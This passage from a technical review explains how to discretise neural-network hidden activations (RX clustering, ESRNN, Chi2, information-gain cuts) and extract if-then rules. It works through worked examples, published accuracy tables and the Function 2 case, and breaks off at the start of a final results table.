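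Cutting only at zero made no significant difference to the accuracy of the rules for the original networks. Pruning removed a large share of the connections but spread the remaining activations more evenly, and cutting at zero then clearly lowered accuracy. González and colleagues avoided this loss by first retraining the networks with a penalty that pushed activations towards -1 or 1, though they could then prune far fewer connections. They argue that pruning concentrates the network's logic in fewer units, so each unit needs more values to express it. RX prunes before it clusters, so a smaller network may need a finer tolerance.

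### When discretising raises accuracy

A changed prediction always lowers fidelity, but it can correct an error. The discretised network's accuracy therefore differs from the original's by at most the share of changed predictions. If the original is 96% accurate and the fidelity is 99%, the new accuracy lies between 95% and 97%.

With two classes, accuracy rises if the original network was wrong on more than half of the examples whose predictions change. These examples tend to lie near the decision boundary, where networks make many of their errors, so gains and losses partly cancel. Discretising might also improve accuracy on new data if the network has used small differences in activation to fit noise in its training examples, since averaging within each cluster removes them.

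The rules that Kamruzzaman and Islam extracted were as accurate as their networks on two medical tasks. Accuracy was 96.28% for breast tumours, which corresponds to 336 correct out of 349 test examples, and 76.56% for diabetes, which corresponds to 294 out of 384. The rules and the networks may still have misclassified different examples.

Lowering the tolerance can make the discretised network less accurate. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and predicts A when the unit's activation is positive and B when it is negative. The activations arrive in the order 0.5, -0.5, 0.05, -0.2.

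- With a tolerance of 0.6, the clusters are {0.5, 0.05} and {-0.5, -0.2}. Their averages are 0.275 and -0.35, and all four predictions stay the same.
- With a tolerance of 0.4, 0.05 starts its own cluster and -0.2 joins it. The average is -0.075, so the prediction for 0.05 switches from A to B and fidelity falls to 75%.
- With a tolerance of 0.2, every value has its own cluster and fidelity returns to 100%.

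### Measured accuracy

Lu and colleagues give results for a single tolerance in their worked example, and Kamruzzaman and Islam chose theirs between 0.1 and 1.0 but did not plot accuracy against tolerance. The closest measurements come from varying the number of values each unit can take. Since a tanh unit with tolerance ε has at most $\lceil 2/\varepsilon \rceil$ clusters, eight values correspond roughly to a tolerance of 0.25, and 32 to 0.06.

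Baluja trained networks whose hidden units computed tanh and rounded the result to one of a set of evenly spaced values. The set had between 2 and 256 values. Rounding has no useful slope for training, so the weight updates used the slope of tanh. One task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with ten classes. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five networks, for different numbers of hidden layers and units per layer.

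| Values per unit | 1 layer, 4 units | 1 layer, 10 units | 1 layer, 100 units | 4 layers, 4 units | 4 layers, 10 units | 4 layers, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 41.4% | 88.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% | 79.9% | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 93.4% | 97.7% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| 16 | 85.2% | 93.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| 64 | 86.6% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 85.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
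| 256 | 85.6% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 98.1% |
| Continuous tanh | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 86.1% | 94.1% | 97.9% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs below eight values per unit, and beyond 16 the differences are small and irregular. Wide layers hardly need more than two values per unit, because many coarse units together can still represent fine distinctions. Narrow layers need more, especially in deep networks. With four layers of four units, going from continuous activations to two values lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points. This matters for rule extraction because it works with networks pruned to a few hidden units.

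Other experiments gave results in the same general range. *No Multiplication?* (2018) found that on MNIST, tanh units with 32 or more levels performed about as well as continuous ones. Across 50 repetitions in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), tanh networks fitted to synthetic data lost only a little accuracy with 4 bits (16 values) per activation.

Baluja's curves are an imperfect guide to RX. His networks trained with the rounding in place, so their weights could adapt to it, whereas RX discretises a network after training. On the other hand, RX places its values where the activations lie instead of spacing them evenly.

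Training with discrete units also explains the largest apparent gain. In classifying points on a checkerboard, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units reached 91.7% accuracy when its units were limited to 16 values, but only 53.4% with continuous tanh units, barely better than guessing. With two hidden layers, both types of network reached about 98%. The continuous network with one layer had evidently failed to learn the task, so the gain doesn't show that rounding a trained network's activations improves its accuracy.

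Baluja also trained networks to reproduce a smooth surface. With two hidden layers of ten units, the error was 3.67 with eight values per unit and still 0.71 with 256, compared with 0.54 for continuous tanh. A classifier can give the same answer despite much of the error from coarse activations, because its answer depends only on which class scores highest. When a network predicts a quantity, any error in the output makes the prediction less accurate.

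## Searching for a good tolerance, and methods that do without one

The aim of the search is to find the fewest clusters with which the network still reaches a required accuracy. Lu and colleagues justified their tolerance of 0.6 as small enough to preserve accuracy and large enough to give few clusters.

RX searches by lowering ε until the accuracy is high enough. The user has to choose the starting value, the size of each reduction and the required accuracy. Large reductions can skip a coarser tolerance that would have met the requirement. A strict accuracy requirement can force the tolerance down because of a single example. For a network that classifies 96.3% of 1,000 training examples correctly, discretisation can add at most 13 errors if the required accuracy is 95%, and none if it is 96.3%.

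A grid search instead tries every tolerance on a fixed list and records the number of clusters and the accuracy for each. Unlike the loop, which stops at the first tolerance that passes, the grid also shows how many fewer clusters would be needed if slightly lower accuracy were acceptable. The extra work is small because each trial takes one pass over the activations and one recalculation of the outputs, with no retraining.

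The list of tolerances to try doesn't have to be long. RX compares ε only with distances between activations, because the founding value of each cluster is itself an activation, so the result can change only when ε crosses one of these distances. The three hidden units in the pruned network of Lu and colleagues had at most 16, 4 and 32 different activations, so there are at most 120 + 6 + 496 = 622 distances. Trying each of them, and one value below the smallest, covers every possible outcome for a given order of the examples. With 1,000 different activations per unit, there are about half a million distances per unit, and a coarse grid is more sensible.

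### A sweep over eight activations

The eight activations clustered earlier, in the first order used, were -0.95, 0.10, 0.90, -0.40, 0.45, 1.00, -0.90 and 0.05. Suppose they come from a network with one hidden unit that answers A when the activation exceeds 0.25 and B otherwise, so it answers A for 0.45, 0.90 and 1.00. The table shows how often the network gives the same answer after RX replaces each activation with the average of its cluster.

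| Tolerance | Range with the same result | Clusters | Discrete values | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 to 1.85 | 2 | -0.54, 0.60 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.05 | 2 | -0.925, 0.35 | 5 of 8 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 3 | -0.925, 0.22, 1.00 | 6 of 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 3 | -0.925, 0.05, 0.95 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 4 | -0.925, -0.40, 0.20, 0.95 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.35 | 5 | -0.925, -0.40, 0.075, 0.45, 0.95 | 8 of 8 |
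| 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 6 | as above, but 0.90 and 1.00 separate | 8 of 8 |
| 0.04 | below 0.05 | 8 | the activations themselves | 8 of 8 |

Agreement drops from seven to five as the tolerance falls from 1.1 to 0.95, and then recovers. A search that repeatedly halves an interval depends on every tolerance below a good one also being good, so it can fail here.

If seven agreements out of eight are enough, RX's loop stops at a tolerance just below 0.80, with three clusters. A tolerance of 1.1 would give the same agreement with two clusters, but RX only uses values between 0 and 1. That limit is not strongly justified for a tanh unit, whose activations can be almost 2 apart, so a grid should include tolerances above 1.

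Keeping all eight answers the same requires a tolerance below 0.35, which gives the unit at least five clusters. Two clusters would be enough if the values up to 0.10 formed one group and those from 0.45 up formed the other, because replacing the values with the group averages, -0.42 and 0.78, preserves every answer. With the activations in this order, no tolerance produces that grouping, because the procedure uses only distances and 0.45 is closer to 0.10 than to 0.90.

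Some other orders do produce it. If -0.40 and 0.90 come first and the tolerance is 0.6, the remaining values join the right clusters. This happens in about 14% of possible orders, so ten random orders have about a 77% chance of including at least one that works. With several hidden units, however, the same order of examples would have to work for all of them.

### A separate tolerance for each hidden unit

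RX, as Lu and colleagues applied it, uses the same ε for every hidden unit. But units with larger output-weight differences need a smaller tolerance, because the error bound is twice the sum, over all hidden units, of each unit's tolerance times its output-weight difference.

Suppose two tanh units have output-weight differences of 4 and 1. Tolerances of 0.2 and 0.2 give a bound of 2 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 2 and allow up to 10 clusters per unit, so up to 100 joint states. Tolerances of 0.1 and 0.6 give the same bound, 2 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 2, but allow up to 20 and 4 clusters, so up to 80 joint states.

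The best division gives every unit an equal share of the permitted error. With $h$ units, a permitted change of $G$ in the gap and weight differences $d_m$, the tolerances are

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{G}{2h\,d_m}.$$

The number of possible joint states is roughly the product of $2/\varepsilon_m$ over the hidden units, so it is smallest when the product of the tolerances is largest. For a fixed sum of $\varepsilon_m d_m$, the product of the tolerances is largest when every $\varepsilon_m d_m$ is equal. In the example, the tolerances become 0.125 and 0.5, which allow at most 16 and 4 clusters, and therefore at most 64 joint states.

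The differences can be much larger in trained networks. *A New Data Mining Scheme Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Sarkar, 2011) reports a diabetes network with two hidden units whose output-weight differences are 2.3 and 63.1. By the equal-share formula, the first unit's tolerance should be about 27 times the second's.

Since the bound is very conservative, the formula is more useful for setting the ratios between tolerances than for setting their sizes. One can set each tolerance to $s/d_m$ and search over the single number $s$. Searching over all the tolerances independently takes much more computation. With ten candidate values for each tolerance, there are 1,000 combinations for three units and 100 million for eight.

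A compromise is to tune one unit at a time while leaving the others as they are, which takes 30 trials for three units. However, the first unit can use up all the permitted errors. If accuracy may fall by one percentage point and coarse clustering of the first unit lowers it by that much, the other units must be clustered without any further loss. Tuning the units in several orders shows whether this has happened.

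### Merging values that lead to the same answer

A method that takes the network's outputs into account can find the two-group solution directly. *Discretization*, a survey by Hussain, Liu and colleagues (1999), calls methods supervised if they use class labels and unsupervised if they do not, so clustering with a tolerance is unsupervised. The survey also separates merging, which starts with every value in its own interval and joins neighbours, from splitting, which starts with one interval and adds cuts.

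ESRNN, the rule-extraction system of Kamruzzaman and Sarkar, is a merging method. It discretises a layer as follows:

1. Find the smallest number of decimals, $d$, to which all activations can be rounded without lowering the network's accuracy.
2. Take the first hidden unit and sort its rounded values.
3. Find the two closest neighbouring values that can be merged without creating a conflict, and merge them. A conflict means that examples of different classes end up with the same values on every hidden unit.
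4. Repeat step 3 until no merge is possible, then go on to the next unit.

Rounding to one decimal leaves at most 21 values between -1 and 1, and rounding to two leaves at most 201. Kamruzzaman and Sarkar used two decimals for all their results. This rounding moves an activation by at most 0.005, so almost all of the simplification comes from the merging.

With the network's answers as the classes, the eight activations merge into two groups. The pairs -0.95 and -0.90, 0.05 and 0.10, and 0.90 and 1.00 merge first. The next closest neighbours are 0.45 and the pair 0.05 and 0.10, which cannot merge because their answers differ. The remaining merges join all the values below the gap between them into one group and all those above it into the other. The method sorts the values, so the order of the examples does not matter.

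The result depends on the order in which the hidden units are processed. Suppose a network has two hidden units and five examples, with the classes B, A, B, A, B in order of the second unit's activation. The first unit has low activations for all the Bs and high ones for both As. If merging starts with the first unit, all its values merge into one, because the second unit's activations still distinguish all five examples. The second unit must then keep all five values, since neighbouring values belong to different classes, and the network has five joint states. If merging starts with the second unit, its values merge into one and the first unit keeps two, giving two joint states. Kamruzzaman and Sarkar acknowledge that different sequences usually give different clusters.

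The merged values also have a different meaning from RX's discrete values. ESRNN replaces the higher value of a pair with the lower, so in the example 0.10 ends up as -0.95, a change of 1.05. The conflict check guarantees only that a table of joint states can give the right answer for each training example, so the network may still give a different answer when the merged values are fed through its output weights. Replacing each group with its average reduces the change, but one should still run the network again to check.

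For the diabetes network, Kamruzzaman and Sarkar report three discrete values: -0.968, 0.004 and 0.976. These have three decimal places, so they are presumably averages of the merged groups. The network classified 76.30% of the training examples and 75.52% of the test examples correctly.

#### A superfluous value in RX's own example

Merging activation values that give the same prediction would have simplified Lu and colleagues' original example. In their table of outputs for the 18 possible joint states, the prediction is the same whether the first hidden unit is 0 or 1, whatever the values of the other two units. With those two units fixed, the difference between the two outputs before the sigmoid changes linearly with the first unit's activation, so every value between 0 and 1 also gives that prediction. Merging 0 and 1 reduces the number of joint states from 18 to 12 without changing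 any prediction.

The third unit, whose discrete values were -1, 0.24 and 1, cannot be simplified in this way. When the second unit is at 0, the network gives the same prediction for 0.24 as for -1 if the first unit is at -1, but the same prediction as for 1 if the first unit is at 0. Merging 0.24 with either neighbour would therefore change a prediction, so the unit needs all three values if all these joint states occur in the data.

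### Chi2

Neighbouring values can also be merged by comparing the classes of their examples instead of their distance. Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroLinear*, use an algorithm called Chi2 for this. It starts with each different activation in its own interval and calculates, for each pair of neighbouring intervals,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{(A_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{R_i\,C_j}{N}.$$

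Here $k$ is the number of classes, $A_{ij}$ is the number of examples of class $j$ in interval $i$, and $R_i$ is the number of examples in interval $i$. $C_j$ is the number of examples of class $j$ in both intervals together, and $N$ is the total number of examples in both. $E_{ij}$ is the expected value of $A_{ij}$ if both intervals had the same mixture of classes. A small $\chi^2$ therefore means that knowing which of the two intervals an example falls in helps little in predicting its class. If $E_{ij}$ would be zero, the algorithm uses 0.05 instead to avoid dividing by zero.

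Chi2 merges the pair of intervals with the smallest $\chi^2$ if that value is below a critical value and the merge creates no conflict. It goes through the units, then raises the critical value and goes through them again. It stops merging a unit's intervals once the best merge would create a conflict. Raising the critical value for all units together is meant to prevent the order of the units from deciding the result, as it can in ESRNN. If a unit ends with a single interval, it is irrelevant and can be removed.

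Two neighbouring intervals that contain only B examples have a $\chi^2$ of 0.10, however many examples there are. An interval with one B next to an interval with one A has a $\chi^2$ of 2. The user sets the starting critical value by choosing a significance level. With two classes, a level of 0.5 gives a critical value of 0.455, so in the eight-value example all neighbours with the same answer merge at once. This leaves one interval with five Bs and one with three As, which have a $\chi^2$ of 8. Merging them would create a conflict, so the algorithm stops.

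Setiono and Liu demonstrate the method on heart disease data from 297 patients. After pruning, their network had two hidden units and ten connections, and it classified 86.14% of the training patients correctly. Chi2 divided the first unit's range at 0.77 and the second's at 0.05 and 0.47, which allows at most six combinations of intervals. The rules built from these intervals had the same training accuracy as the network.

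The rules were right about only 86.14% of the training patients. If Chi2 had used the true classes of all patients and allowed no conflicts, the rules could have been right about every one. The labels must therefore have been the network's own predictions, or the misclassified patients must have been left out. The network's predictions are the better labels for describing the network, because a merge without conflicts then preserves fidelity.

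Using true classes can also produce far too many intervals. Suppose the true class at 0.90 in the eight-value example is B. Then 0.45, 0.90 and 1.00 have the classes A, B and A, so none of them can merge, and this one difference raises the number of groups from two to four.

A less strict rule allows a few conflicts. Hussain and colleagues measure these with an inconsistency count. For each combination of discrete values, one counts the examples that have it but fall outside their most common class, then adds up these counts. The total is the smallest number of training errors that any table based on those discrete values can make. Allowing a count of 1 restores the two groups in the example.

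Chi2 ignores the distance between activations, so it can place a boundary far from the point where the network's output changes. In the heart network, the first hidden unit had only one input left, the patient's sex, so its only activations were 0 and 0.77, and the boundary is at 0.77. This is harmless for a unit with two possible activations. But if the eight-value example followed the same convention, the boundary would be at 0.45, and every new activation between 0.25 and 0.45 would count as B although the network outputs A. Placing the boundary halfway between the neighbouring activations, at 0.275, would avoid most of these errors.

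### Choosing cuts by information gain

Splitting methods look for the best place to divide a unit's range. A common measure is information gain, the amount by which a cut reduces uncertainty about the class. With three As and five Bs, that uncertainty (the entropy) is

$$-\tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{3}{8}-\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2\tfrac{5}{8} = 0.954 \text{ bits}.$$

A cut between 0.10 and 0.45 separates the classes completely, so its gain is the full 0.954 bits. A cut between 0.45 and 0.90 leaves one A among the five Bs and gains only 0.467 bits.

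The FERNN algorithm, published in 2000, uses information gain to decide which hidden units are relevant, then makes one such cut in each relevant unit's activations, dividing them into two intervals. It also picks out the input connections with large weights. Its main advantage is speed, since it works on a fully connected network and avoids repeated pruning and retraining. Its decision trees were comparable in size and accuracy to those from a method that prunes and retrains.

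FERNN needs labels but no tolerance. However, one cut per unit is too coarse for some networks. A single cut could not represent the third unit of Lu and colleagues, because the network has to distinguish an activation of 0.24 from -1 in one situation and from 1 in another. A decision tree can represent this unit if it is allowed to cut the same unit again at a lower node.

*Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (González, 2017) extends the idea to networks with several hidden layers. The method works backwards from the output. Once it has chosen thresholds for one layer, it labels every example by which side of each threshold its activations fall on, and uses these labels to choose thresholds for the layer before. It considers only the midpoints between neighbouring activations with different labels, which is enough because Fayyad proved in 1992 that the cut with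 the highest information gain always lies at such a boundary. Of the seven gaps between the eight activations, only the one between 0.10 and 0.45 is a candidate.

### Other criteria without labels

A tolerance fixes the size of the clusters but not their number. González describes a search that fixes the number instead, using k-means, which sorts values into $k$ clusters by repeatedly assigning each value to the nearest cluster average and recalculating the averages. The search starts with a chosen $k$ for every unit. Beginning in the last hidden layer, it lowers $k$ by one for a single unit at a time until the network's accuracy drops, then undoes the last reduction.

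This removes the tolerance but not its main weakness. If k-means finds the tightest possible clusters each time, the eight activations keep full agreement down to five clusters. With four, 0.45 joins 0.05 and 0.10, and its answer changes from A to B. The search therefore stops at five, as the search over ε does. Continuing to two clusters would not help, because the tightest two have their boundary between -0.40 and 0.05, which changes two answers.

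The Modified RX algorithm of Hruschka and Ebecken sets the tolerance to a multiple of the standard deviation of each unit's activations, so the tolerance adapts to how widely they spread. The user still has to choose the multiple. Hruschka and Ebecken used 2 for the iris data and 1 for the diabetes data.

If the tolerance is a multiple of the standard deviation, the multiple should be at least 1. Not every value can lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, so a multiple of 1 always groups something. With a smaller multiple, the algorithm can group nothing and run forever. For example, if half of a unit's activations are -1 and half are 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so a multiple of 0.9 groups none of them. A multiple of 1 groups them all into a single cluster with an average of 0, which loses the distinction between the unit's two values.

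On observations of fog at Rio de Janeiro's international airport, the network distinguished wet from dry fog with 89% accuracy and the rules did so with 80%. The network did equally well on both kinds, but the rules were right for 83.5% of the wet-fog cases and only 60% of the dry-fog cases. The overall figure understates the rules' loss of accuracy on dry fog because wet fog was much more common.

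After the rules for the diabetes data reached only 41% accuracy, Hruschka and Ebecken tried a classification tree on the hidden activations instead. Its rules classified 76.3% of the examples correctly. The tree chooses its cuts by class, so the result suggests that the activations contained the information needed to separate the classes and that clustering by distance had lost it. The comparison is imperfect because the tree was applied to a network with three hidden units and the clustering to one with eight.

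#### Genetic clustering

Clustering each unit separately ignores how the units vary together. In *A clustering genetic algorithm for extracting rules from multilayer perceptions*, Hruschka and Ebecken (2002) cluster whole vectors of activations, with one value per hidden unit, and do not fix the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate groupings. In each generation it copies clusters from one candidate into another, splits some clusters, deletes others, and favours the candidates with the best score.

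The score is the average silhouette width. For an example $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 if the example fits its own cluster much better than any other, and negative if it would fit another one better. An example alone in its cluster scores 0.

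On the iris data, the best grouping had three clusters of 50, 49 and 51 flowers, and rules based on it classified 96% of the flowers correctly. Clustering the two input measurements directly gave 88%, so the hidden layer had made the classes easier to separate. The genetic search contributed little here, because the best grouping was already in the initial population, which a simpler method had built by picking representative examples and assigning the others to the nearest one.

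Hruschka and Ebecken clustered the hidden units' weighted sums, before tanh is applied. This can separate examples whose activations are effectively identical when they reach the output layer. For example, the second unit's weighted sums were between 69 and 114 for one iris cluster and between 3 and 47 for another, but after tanh nearly all of them are indistinguishable from 1. The two clusters still correspond to different network states, because the first unit's sums are positive for one and negative for the other.

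Silhouettes, like a tolerance, depend only on distances, so they don't measure whether the clusters preserve the network's answers. For the eight activations, the five clusters found with a tolerance of 0.3 score 0.64, and the two groups on either side of 0.25 score 0.50. The algorithm would therefore choose the five clusters, although the two groups are enough to preserve every answer.

The second test used 1,226 weather records in seven classes. Hruschka and Ebecken clustered only the training examples of wet fog and obtained two rules, which separated wet fog from other weather with 71.37% accuracy on the test examples. Answering "not wet fog" every time would have given 58.5%. Clustering the network's six inputs directly gave 73.79% but required eight rules.

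### Checking on held-out data

Merging without conflicts preserves the answers on the training examples by design, as does a very small tolerance. Both methods therefore need to be checked on examples not used in training or clustering.

The average test accuracies that Setiono and Liu report for *NeuroLinear* show how much can change. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times, training 100 networks for each data set. In each run, each tenth of the data served once as the test set for a network trained on the rest.

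| Data set | Pruned networks | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 83.84% | 83.64% |
| Boston housing | 81.52% | 80.60% |
| Heart disease | 78.92% | 78.15% |
| Breast cancer | 94.57% | 95.73% |
| Sonar | 88.63% | 85.39% |

The differences are about one percentage point or less on four of the data sets. The largest loss is 3.2 points on the sonar data, which has 60 continuous inputs and only 208 examples.

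Hruschka and Ebecken did not cross-validate their genetic method on the iris data, and argued that cross-validation is of limited use for evaluating rule extraction. That is reasonable when the aim is to describe one particular network, since cross-validation trains a new network for each fold and so evaluates the whole procedure. But that network still needs a test on new inputs, and their 96% comes from the same 150 flowers they used for training and clustering.

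Choosing the tolerance on held-out examples makes those examples part of the fitting. The safest arrangement uses one set for training and clustering, a validation set for choosing the tolerance, and a test set for measuring the final result once. González recommends using a validation set to decide when to stop retraining a pruned network, which is a similar decision.

With few validation examples, small differences in accuracy can easily be due to chance. If the true accuracy is 90%, the accuracy measured on 200 examples has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Which of 20 tolerances scores best therefore depends partly on chance, and its validation accuracy will tend to overestimate its true accuracy.

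Fidelity is usually the better measure for choosing a tolerance, because it limits how far the accuracy can change. It can also be measured on unlabelled examples, which are often plentiful, because it requires only the network's predictions, not the true classes. A reasonable procedure is to set a minimum fidelity in advance and take the discretisation with the fewest joint states that reaches it on the validation set. For methods that produce a table of observed states, an example whose joint state is missing from the table should count as a disagreement.

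## From discrete activations to if-then rules

Once every hidden unit has only a few discrete values, the rest of RX needs no more training or clustering. Lu and colleagues turn the discretised network into rules in three further steps:

2. List every possible joint state, feed it through the output weights and note the predicted class. Write rules that give the right class for every joint state in this table.
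3. Take the discrete values that appear in those rules. For each one, list the combinations of inputs that produce it, and write rules from inputs to that value.
4. Replace each discrete value in the rules from step 2 with the input conditions from step 3. The resulting rules lead directly from inputs to classes.

Working through the hidden layer keeps the tables short. The pruned network in the paper's main example has seven binary inputs, so a direct table from inputs to classes would have 128 rows. RX needs 70 rows in total, with 18 for the joint states of the three hidden units and 16, 4 and 32 for their inputs. The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. If three hidden units had ten separate inputs each, the direct table would have more than a billion rows, while the three input tables would have 3,072 in total. For a hidden unit that still has too many inputs, Lu and colleagues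 train a small extra network to describe it.

### Function 2 and its inputs

The main example is Function 2, one of ten artificial classification problems that Agrawal and colleagues published in 1993. It describes people by nine attributes, including salary, age, education and house value, and divides them into Group A and Group B. Only age and salary decide the group. Someone belongs to Group A in these cases:

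- under 40, with a salary from 50,000 to 100,000
- aged 40 to 59, with a salary from 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary from 25,000 to 75,000

Everyone else belongs to Group B. A third attribute, commission, carries some of the same information as salary, because it is zero for anyone who earns 75,000 or more and at least 10,000 for everyone else. Lu and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with a random perturbation of 5%.

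They coded salary, commission and age like the markings on a thermometer. Salary has six binary inputs, and each additional 25,000 switches on one more of them. A salary below 25,000 is 000001, one from 25,000 up to 50,000 is 000011, and so on. Each input therefore answers a yes-or-no question about whether the value has reached some level. Seven inputs survived pruning:

| Input | Equals 1 when |
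|---|---|
| $I_1$ | salary is at least 125,000 |
| $I_2$ | salary is at least 100,000 |
| $I_4$ | salary is at least 50,000 |
| $I_5$ | salary is at least 25,000 |
| $I_{13}$ | commission is above zero |
| $I_{15}$ | age is at least 60 |
| $I_{17}$ | age is at least 40 |

According to the paper's text, $I_{17}$ is 1 for ages between 20 and 40. This contradicts the coding scheme, and if it were true, the extracted rules would not match Function 2.

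Pruning reduces the network from 386 links to 17. Clustering the activations with a tolerance of 0.6 then gives the three hidden units three, two and three discrete values, so there are 18 possible joint states.

### From joint states to groups

The network has one output for each of the two groups, and the outputs add up to 1 in every joint state. The table shows the output for Group A, where $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are the discrete values of the three hidden units.

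| $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ | $\alpha_3 = -1$ | $\alpha_3 = 0.24$ | $\alpha_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| -1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The output is above 0.5 in five of the 18 joint states. Three rules cover exactly these five, and every other state belongs to Group B:

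- If $\alpha_2 = 0$ and $\alpha_3 = -1$, then Group A.
- If $\alpha_1 = -1$, $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\alpha_3 = -1$, then Group A.
- If $\alpha_1 = -1$, $\alpha_2 = 0$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.24$, then Group A.

The rule without a condition on $\alpha_1$ covers three of the five states. With a table this small, one can find and check the rules by hand. For larger tables, Lu and colleagues refer to X2R, a program by Liu that generates rules.

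### From inputs to discrete values

Five discrete values appear in the three rules, and step 3 finds the inputs that produce each of them. Translated from the binary inputs, the conditions are:

| Discrete value | Produced by |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_1 = -1$ | some commission |
| | or: salary below 125,000, no commission, age 40 to 59 |
| $\alpha_2 = 0$ | salary below 100,000, age under 40 |
| $\alpha_2 = 1$ | salary of at least 100,000 |
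| | or: age 40 or over |
| $\alpha_3 = -1$ | no commission |
| | or: salary of at least 25,000, age 60 or over |
| $\alpha_3 = 0.24$ | salary of at least 50,000, some commission, age under 40 |
| | or: salary below 25,000, some commission, age 60 or over |

The values $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_3 = 1$ need no conditions because they appear in no rule for Group A. The 0 for the second unit is an exact activation. Both of the unit's inputs are 0 for people under 40 who earn less than 100,000, and pruning removed its threshold, so the activation is tanh(0) = 0.

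### Substitution, and a rule nobody can satisfy

The rule "$\alpha_2 = 0$ and $\alpha_3 = -1$" produces two candidates, because one input condition gives $\alpha_2 = 0$ and either of two gives $\alpha_3 = -1$. One candidate describes people under 40 who earn less than 100,000 and receive no commission. The other requires a salary from 25,000 up to 100,000 and an age that is both under 40 ($I_{17} = 0$) and at least 60 ($I_{15} = 1$). Lu and colleagues discard it because the thermometer code never produces that combination of inputs.

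Candidates like this arise because step 3 describes each hidden unit separately and does not check whether the conditions for two units can hold for the same person. The paper shows only this one, but working through all the combinations gives 14 candidates:

| Rule on discrete values | Candidates | Impossible | Redundant | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_2 = 0$, $\alpha_3 = -1$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
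| $\alpha_1 = -1$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\alpha_3 = -1$ | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| $\alpha_1 = -1$, $\alpha_2 = 0$, $\alpha_3 = 0.24$ | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the nine impossible candidates require some input to be both 0 and 1, so a program can reject them without knowing what the inputs mean. Rejecting the other three requires knowing about the data. Two combine an age under 40 with an age of at least 60, and one combines a salary of at least 100,000 with a commission. The redundant candidate is a special case of a rule that is kept.

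Four rules and a default remain:

1. If salary is below 100,000, there is no commission and age is under 40, then Group A.
2. If salary is at least 25,000, there is some commission and age is 60 or over, then Group A.
3. If salary is below 125,000, there is no commission and age is 40 to 59, then Group A.
4. If salary is at least 50,000 and below 100,000, there is some commission and age is under 40, then Group A.
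5. Otherwise, Group B.

People with no commission earn at least 75,000, and people with some commission earn less. For people under 40, rule 1 therefore covers salaries from 75,000 to 100,000 and rule 4 covers salaries from 50,000 to 75,000, which together make up the first case of Function 2. Rule 2 is the case for people aged 60 and over, and rule 3 is the case for people aged 40 to 59. The rules differ from Function 2 only for salaries exactly at an upper limit, such as 100,000.

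The printed version of rule 4 leaves out the condition on commission. This does no harm, but rule 4 then covers everyone under 40 who earns between 50,000 and 100,000, so rule 1 is unnecessary and three rules and the default would have been enough.

The default is essential to the description. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* calls a set of rules exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for every input. The four rules for Group A are not exhaustive without the default, because they would also fit a network that put everybody in Group A.

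Under the input conditions, at most nine of the 18 joint states can occur. If $\alpha_3$ is 0.24 or 1, the person must have some commission, which makes $\alpha_1$ equal to -1. This excludes eight states. The state $(-1, 0, -1)$ is also impossible, because $\alpha_2 = 0$ requires an age under 40, and at that age $\alpha_1 = -1$ requires some commission while $\alpha_3 = -1$ requires none. Step 2 therefore classified at least nine states that no person can produce, including one of the five assigned to Group A.

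### Comparison with a decision tree

Lu and colleagues compared their rules with those of C4.5rules, which derives rules from C4.5 decision trees. On the same data, C4.5rules produced 18 rules, eight for Group A and ten for Group B. One of the eight depends on house value and another on loan size, though neither affects which group a person belongs to. A third assigns people aged 51 or under to Group A if they earn between 125,706 and 127,088. Function 2 puts all these people in Group B, so C4.5rules must have fitted the rule to noise.

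C4.5 correctly classified 98.7% of the training examples and 96.0% of the 1,000 test examples. The pruned network was less accurate on the training examples, at 96.3%, but classified 100% of the test examples correctly. Its 37 training errors are probably due to the perturbation, since its rules match Function 2 and it made no errors on the test data.

However, the comparison favours the network in one respect. Before training, Lu and colleagues cut salary into bands of 25,000 and age into bands of ten years, and every limit in Function 2 lies on one of these cuts. The network only had to choose among a few limits, which included all the correct ones. C4.5rules had to find the limits itself from the original numbers, as cut points such as 98,469 and 45,910 in its output show. A fair test would have given both methods the same bands, or used a function whose limits fell inside the bands.

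### The other functions

Lu and colleagues tested eight of the ten functions. They left out Functions 8 and 10 because nearly all the examples would have belonged to one class. The published accuracies are for the pruned networks, and the paper has no corresponding table for the extracted rules.

| Function | Network, test | C4.5, test | Network, training | C4.5, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
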